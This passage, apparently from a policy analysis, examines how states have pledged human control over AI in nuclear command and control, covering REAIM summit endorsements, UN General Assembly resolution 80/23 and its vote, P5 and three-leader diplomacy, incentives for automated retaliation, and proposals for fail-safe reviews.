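| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Russia | Not invited | Did not endorse | No known endorsement | Did not endorse |

Of the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT's recognised five, only Pakistan has clearly endorsed one of these documents, at A Coruña. India and Israel are not on the Hague or A Coruña lists of endorsing states. Depp noted in March 2024 that India, Israel and Pakistan had not signed the Political Declaration or made any statement about human control of nuclear weapons. It is harder to tell who endorsed the Seoul document, because South Korea announced the total without naming the states. There is no sign that North Korea has endorsed the Political Declaration or any of the three summit documents.

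China rejected the Seoul text, which has a nuclear clause, and two months later Xi affirmed human control in Lima in narrower terms. Beijing may have objected to the words "informing and executing" in that clause. The clause cannot be the whole explanation, though, because China also declined the revised Political Declaration and the A Coruña text, neither of which has a nuclear clause.

Chinese diplomats have long preferred to work through the United Nations. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* reported from The Hague that China recommended doing so even as it signed the Call to Action. Analysts whom Wang consulted in 2023 thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options. The Call to Action suited these preferences because it consisted mostly of invitations to study and talk.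 The Political Declaration was an American document with specific measures, and the endorsers of the Seoul Blueprint acknowledged it by name. This explanation fits the pattern of endorsements better than one based on the nuclear clause, but it is an inference.

The Biden administration used the summits to spread principles that the Pentagon had already adopted, so endorsing them required few concessions. The Trump administration did not endorse the A Coruña text. RSIS points to worsening American relations with Europe, including over a possible American annexation of Greenland, and with China. A general dislike of international rules on AI could also have played a part. The text's content does little to explain the decision, since the American declaration had also included testing, legal reviews and training.

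### The General Assembly resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. They sponsored resolution 79/239 in 2024 and resolution 80/58 in 2025, both on AI in the military domain and what it means for peace and security. Between the two resolutions, the Secretary-General published a report with contributions from governments. Under the second resolution, states were to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

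RSIS rejects the idea that this UN track drew states away from REAIM, pointing out that the same two governments were behind both. The resolutions brought ideas from the summits to a larger audience, including Russia and India, and met China's request for a UN venue.

"The military domain", as ordinarily read, includes nuclear forces, so a government could raise nuclear command in these exchanges. But both resolutions cover military AI in general, and the Assembly addressed AI in nuclear command separately, in resolution 80/23. The general resolutions are therefore weak evidence that the UN has agreed on anything about human control of nuclear weapons.

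### What the endorsements are worth

Supporters of these texts see them as the early stage of a norm, an expectation that governments come to follow even without a treaty. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, quoted in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, called the Political Declaration "incredibly significant" and thought it could lead towards binding agreement. An earlier RSIS commentary (2025) named human control as one of three points in the Seoul Blueprint that could help such norms develop. The history of the nuclear clause gives this view some support. Three allies wrote the sentence in 2022, and 61 states backed it two years later. Any of those states can now cite it to a nuclear power that seems to be moving away from it.

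Some of the endorsers without nuclear weapons also have roles in nuclear warning or delivery, so how they test their warning software and train their crews matters. Canada, which endorsed the Political Declaration, helps run NORAD, the joint command that would warn of a missile attack on North America. Germany backed the Seoul Blueprint, and its air force trains to deliver American nuclear bombs based on German territory.

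However, most endorsers could not break the nuclear clause, because they have no nuclear weapons and no part in other states' nuclear operations. The nuclear-armed states known to have endorsed the Seoul document are the same three that had already made the pledge in 2022. Seoul therefore produced no publicly known new commitment from a state that could let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Depp, who supports the Political Declaration, concedes that talking only to those who already agree is "simply writing down an existing norm".

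Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons go further and argue that non-binding texts like these do harm. One official of Stop Killer Robots called the February 2023 declaration "an attempt to radically undermine" the effort to negotiate a treaty. This criticism has less force for nuclear command, where no treaty negotiation was under way. Human Rights Watch proposes a stricter standard in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It wants states to keep military systems "within the cognitive capacities of users" and to make sure that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice while a human nominally decides. An officer who glances at an alert for ten seconds would probably not meet this standard, which goes further than any of the four texts.

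So far, the sceptics have the stronger case on nuclear weapons. The clause spread quickly among states that had nothing to give up, and the next summit's text then omitted it without any public dispute. The main benefit is a tested wording, including the rider, that governments opposed to nuclear weapons have shown they can accept. Depp argued in 2024 that the United States should take the clause to the states whose agreement would matter most, and that the P5 Process was the best place to do so.

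## AI in the talks among the five nuclear-weapon states and at the United Nations

The Biden administration soon made much the same appeal that Depp had recommended. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged Russia and China to match the pledge that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022, and said such a statement would be very welcome among the five. China responded six months later in Lima with a narrower statement, made jointly with the United States alone. Russia has made no known declaration of this kind.

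The five do not appear to have issued any joint statement on AI either. The best evidence is a General Assembly resolution of December 2025, whose preamble lists existing affirmations of human control. The list includes one by China and the United States and another by France and Britain, but none by Russia or by the five together. There is no sign of a joint statement since then. The P5 Process could adopt wording from the pledges made outside it, but so far it has not.

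### What the General Assembly asked for

Mexico began consultations on the resolution in July 2025 and presented its draft that October to the First Committee, which handles disarmament. The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly:

- demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated;
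- urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming this control and ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use;
- asks them to put those policies into practice and, where national security allows, to tell relevant forums how;
- calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on its agenda for 2026.

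The Assembly's demand covers much more of the chain of command than the Lima affirmation does. In the false-warning example, the software that reported thirty missiles is part of a system that humans must keep under their control. But oversight of a system is a looser requirement than the human involvement in every critical action that the three powers promised in 2022. A government could argue that the engineers who approved the software and the officers who monitor it already provide all the oversight the Assembly wants.

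Some supporters also criticised the text. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text did not address what human control requires in the nuclear field or set out the follow-up work in concrete terms, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition to seek agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it.

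### How the five voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, as did Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour of the resolution, although several had already promised part of what it calls for.

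In a joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three Western powers objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. They then repeated their own pledge in full, including the phrase "all actions critical to informing and executing". So the Trump administration endorsed the original wording in October 2025, seven months before it submitted the national report that left out "all actions critical to".

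Their complaint has some basis, because the only benefits of AI that the preamble mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification, and it does not consider whether software might catch a false alarm. But this is a weak reason to vote against the resolution. Australia also wanted more on the opportunities and voted in favour, while Japan shared the concern about balance and abstained. RSIS more convincingly suggests that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against the expectations about conduct that even a non-binding resolution can create. A government that is content to describe its own practice may still object when the Assembly demands that practice and asks for a report on how it works.

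On the same day, the United States and Russia also voted against the general resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. Britain, France and China did not oppose it or abstain. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, but this time its delegation warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over AI, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told a UN meeting that September that the United States "totally" rejects such efforts by international bodies. Britain and France seem to accept UN discussion of military AI but resist instructions about their nuclear forces.

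RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Russia's reasons differed from those of the three Western states, so this description leaves China's position unclear. China's abstention fits its earlier reluctance to endorse longer texts written by others.

States without nuclear weapons have continued to press the issue. In early December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for those weapons to stay under human control, given the risks of AI, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend the conference where the parties made this call.

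### Russia's case for waiting

Russia gave the fullest explanation of its vote before the committee acted. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, the Russian delegate said that separating the nuclear uses of AI from the wider question of strategic stability is counterproductive, and that the subject is so sensitive that it should be discussed primarily among states that have nuclear weapons. The delegate also called the initiative "clearly premature" because governments have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment would be open to widely varying interpretations.

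The point about definitions is fair, and SIPRI and Jiang have also made it, but it does not explain why Russia has made no statement of its own. The other four states made theirs without agreed definitions. In January 2022, Russia joined them in affirming that a nuclear war must never be fought, which is no more precise than their statements on human control. Russia could promise that only a human will decide on nuclear use and leave the harder terms for later.

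The objection about strategic stability is harder to dismiss. Moscow uses that phrase to cover missile defence, long-range conventional weapons and other things that might threaten its ability to retaliate. A state that fears losing its leadership in a surprise attack has more reason to automate its response, so a pledge about automation is connected to those other weapons. But linking AI to all these issues also delays a simple pledge until the hardest negotiations are settled.

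Russia's conduct elsewhere is consistent with wanting to keep the subject out of larger forums. Its opposition weakened the outcome of UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). That month a UN committee approved Russia's draft resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft leaves out military uses, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

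If Russia means what it said in 2025, the P5 Process should suit it. All the participants have nuclear weapons, the meetings are private and strategic stability is already on the agenda. The five states also published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, under Chinese leadership. A second glossary that defined "human control" and "decision support" would directly address Russia's complaint. Russia's willingness to work on one would be a better test of its position than another vote at the United Nations.

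### The Review Conference and the October meeting

The 2026 NPT Review Conference gave the five states a chance to present their pledges to the treaty's other parties. It ended on 22 May without consensus, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The conference therefore agreed on no wording about AI. The commitments in the American and French national reports still stand, but only as unilateral statements.

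At the conference on 27 April, France's foreign minister announced what France wanted the five to discuss in 2026: measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, the entry into force of the treaty banning nuclear tests, and strategic stability, where discussions might lead to a new security framework. The list did not mention AI by name. France could raise it under strategic risks or strategic stability, and discussing it under strategic stability would also meet Russia's demand for an integrated discussion. But the five could easily postpone a subject that does not have its own place on the agenda.

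Officials of the five then met in New York in the week of 5 October, alongside the First Committee. They did not publicise the meeting, but diplomats told Arms Control Today about it anonymously. AI could have come up in their discussion of nuclear doctrine, since a state's reliance on automated warning affects how it would behave in a crisis, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

Nuclear testing caused friction that week. At a public UN event on 8 October, Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, repeated the charge that China had carried out a nuclear test in 2020. Several diplomatic observers called the presentation "confrontational". A year earlier, the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) had said that disarmament did not suffer from "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and had blamed China and Russia for not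 engaging in meaningful arms control. A government that holds this view is unlikely to spend much effort on a five-power sentence about AI unless it sees the sentence as a way into arms control talks with China and Russia.

### Three leaders in Shenzhen

Six weeks after the October meeting, Trump, Xi and Putin held their talks in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. In the last, they reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise a dialogue among their three countries on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI or human control. Britain and France, which had made the same affirmation with the other three in 2022, had no part in the declaration.

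The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that Sam Nunn co-founded, had suggested what a good result might contain. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) proposed that all three countries commit to "meaningful human control over nuclear-use decisions", set up senior-level channels for discussing AI and nuclear risk, and each regularly review the safety of their own nuclear systems. None of these is in the declaration. The organisation had also advised modest expectations, and said that a clear instruction from the leaders to begin dialogue would itself be significant. By that lower standard the meeting achieved something, though the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the statement laid out no steps for managing nuclear risks.

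A clear advantage of the three-way dialogue for AI is that it includes Russia and has its president's backing. It also largely meets the conditions Russia set at the UN, since only nuclear-armed states take part and AI could be one topic among several. China's record also suggests this format could work, since Xi accepted the core of the 2022 pledge only in private talks with Washington. If Putin accepted it too, all five states would have affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a joint P5 statement would need little more than drafting.

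The drawback would probably be narrower wording. Britain and France, the two most consistent supporters of the inform-and-execute formula, would not take part. The only sentence that China has accepted covers the decision alone, so a three-way text would most likely copy the Lima wording. Once the three largest nuclear powers had agreed on that, London and Paris would have little chance of widening it. Participants in the Shenzhen dialogue also have no duty to report to the NPT's other parties, as the five do through the P5 Process's link to the treaty.

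So far, smaller formats have done more to produce commitments than the P5 Process has, and it makes little sense to delay a promise from Russia for the sake of the larger group. But commitments made at leaders' meetings have been poorly followed up, as the long pause after Lima showed. Officials of the five states could do the follow-up work if their governments told them to. Moscow also has a practical reason to want this, since it has long argued that British and French weapons should count in arms control.

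Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements outside traditional arms control. It argues that concern about AI has created diplomatic momentum that nuclear diplomacy lacks, and that the speed of AI development is less of an obstacle than people suppose. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to systems that will still be in development for years. Because companies develop much of the technology, some testing standards are already public, and governments could refer to them without revealing secret programmes. This argument is persuasive on testing methods but less so on the main difficulty for nuclear command, which is that the system being tested and the result would still be secret, even though the method may be public.

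### Between a promise and a safeguard

Armed forces are already using AI without waiting for a definition. The commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission and help analyse vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Scharre and Depp's judgment that nuclear operations are a lower priority in the Pentagon's use of AI. Both may be right, because the command does much planning and intelligence work outside the launch sequence. But the commander's remark suggests that the distinction between that work and the launch sequence is becoming less useful.

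None of the pledges includes instructions for the people who build or operate these systems. In the false-warning example, a government would have to find every point where software filters what the officer sees and decide which of those points are critical. It would then have to ensure that the officer had time to check a report and hold it back. It would also need to test the system with both false and accurate reports, and repeat the tests whenever the software changed. This work could take years, and some of it would have to continue for as long as the system was in use.

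Testing is especially difficult. RSIS points out that nuclear command offers limited data for training a model or measuring its accuracy, so software that does well in simulations may perform poorly in real operations. No warning centre has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. An enemy might also tamper with the training data so that the software ignores particular threats, and the fault could stay hidden until a crisis.

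### Why a state might prefer automation

Governments may also see an advantage in less human control. Nuclear threats are usually hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying them out would be suicidal. A leader who could show that a machine would launch automatically might make the threat more believable, because the leader could no longer back down at the last moment.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a survey experiment that tested this idea on British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia would carry it out through automation. The result matters because the threat in the scenario supports an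 invasion, whereas arguments for automated retaliation usually concern deterring a first strike.

It shows how people in one country respond to an imagined crisis, and a cabinet with intelligence reports and allies to consult might behave differently. The scenario also leaves out the difficulty Russia would have in convincing NATO that the automatic system existed and that nobody could switch it off. That is as hard to prove from outside as a promise that no such system exists. The state making the threat would also have to live with the system, including its false alarms.

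The finding still gives a state a reason to avoid a clear pledge, since staying silent keeps the option open. But none of the reasons Russia gave for its vote resembles that motive, so attributing it to Russia would require more evidence. The best-known Russian precedent, Perimeter, also would not necessarily prevent Russia from making a pledge like Lima's. Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, as a Cold War Soviet system that monitored for a nuclear attack and passed launch authority to a lower-level official if it could not reach the leadership. The delegation was automatic, but a human still made the final decision. A pledge that required human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons would arguably permit this, but one that reserved the decision to the head of state would not.

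### Fail-safe reviews

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and regular examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, intended to make them as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Countries could make progress this way without waiting for rivals to agree. The US Congress ordered an independent review of this kind in the defence law for fiscal year 2022.

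The organisation shares the worry that human control means little if leaders depend on assessments produced by AI. It adds that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand the models. Older reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but those assumptions may no longer hold with AI.

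In the false-warning example, a good review might have found that the satellite and radar data passed through the same software, or that officers almost never questioned its reports. No pledge made since 2022 requires anyone to look for either fault. A review also requires less of an opponent than arms control does, because Russia would not have to show its warning software to the Americans. Each government also has its own interest in not starting a nuclear war by mistake.

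The same privacy makes a review less useful to anyone else, because a rival cannot see whether the reviewers were independent, whether they found anything or whether the government acted on their findings. A review might also give leaders unwarranted confidence in the software if the reviewers share its developers' assumptions. Governments could reduce these problems by announcing when they hold reviews and describing the methods, while keeping the findings secret. The five states could compare those methods through the P5 Process without disclosing weaknesses, which would be a more useful first task than negotiating further wording on human control.
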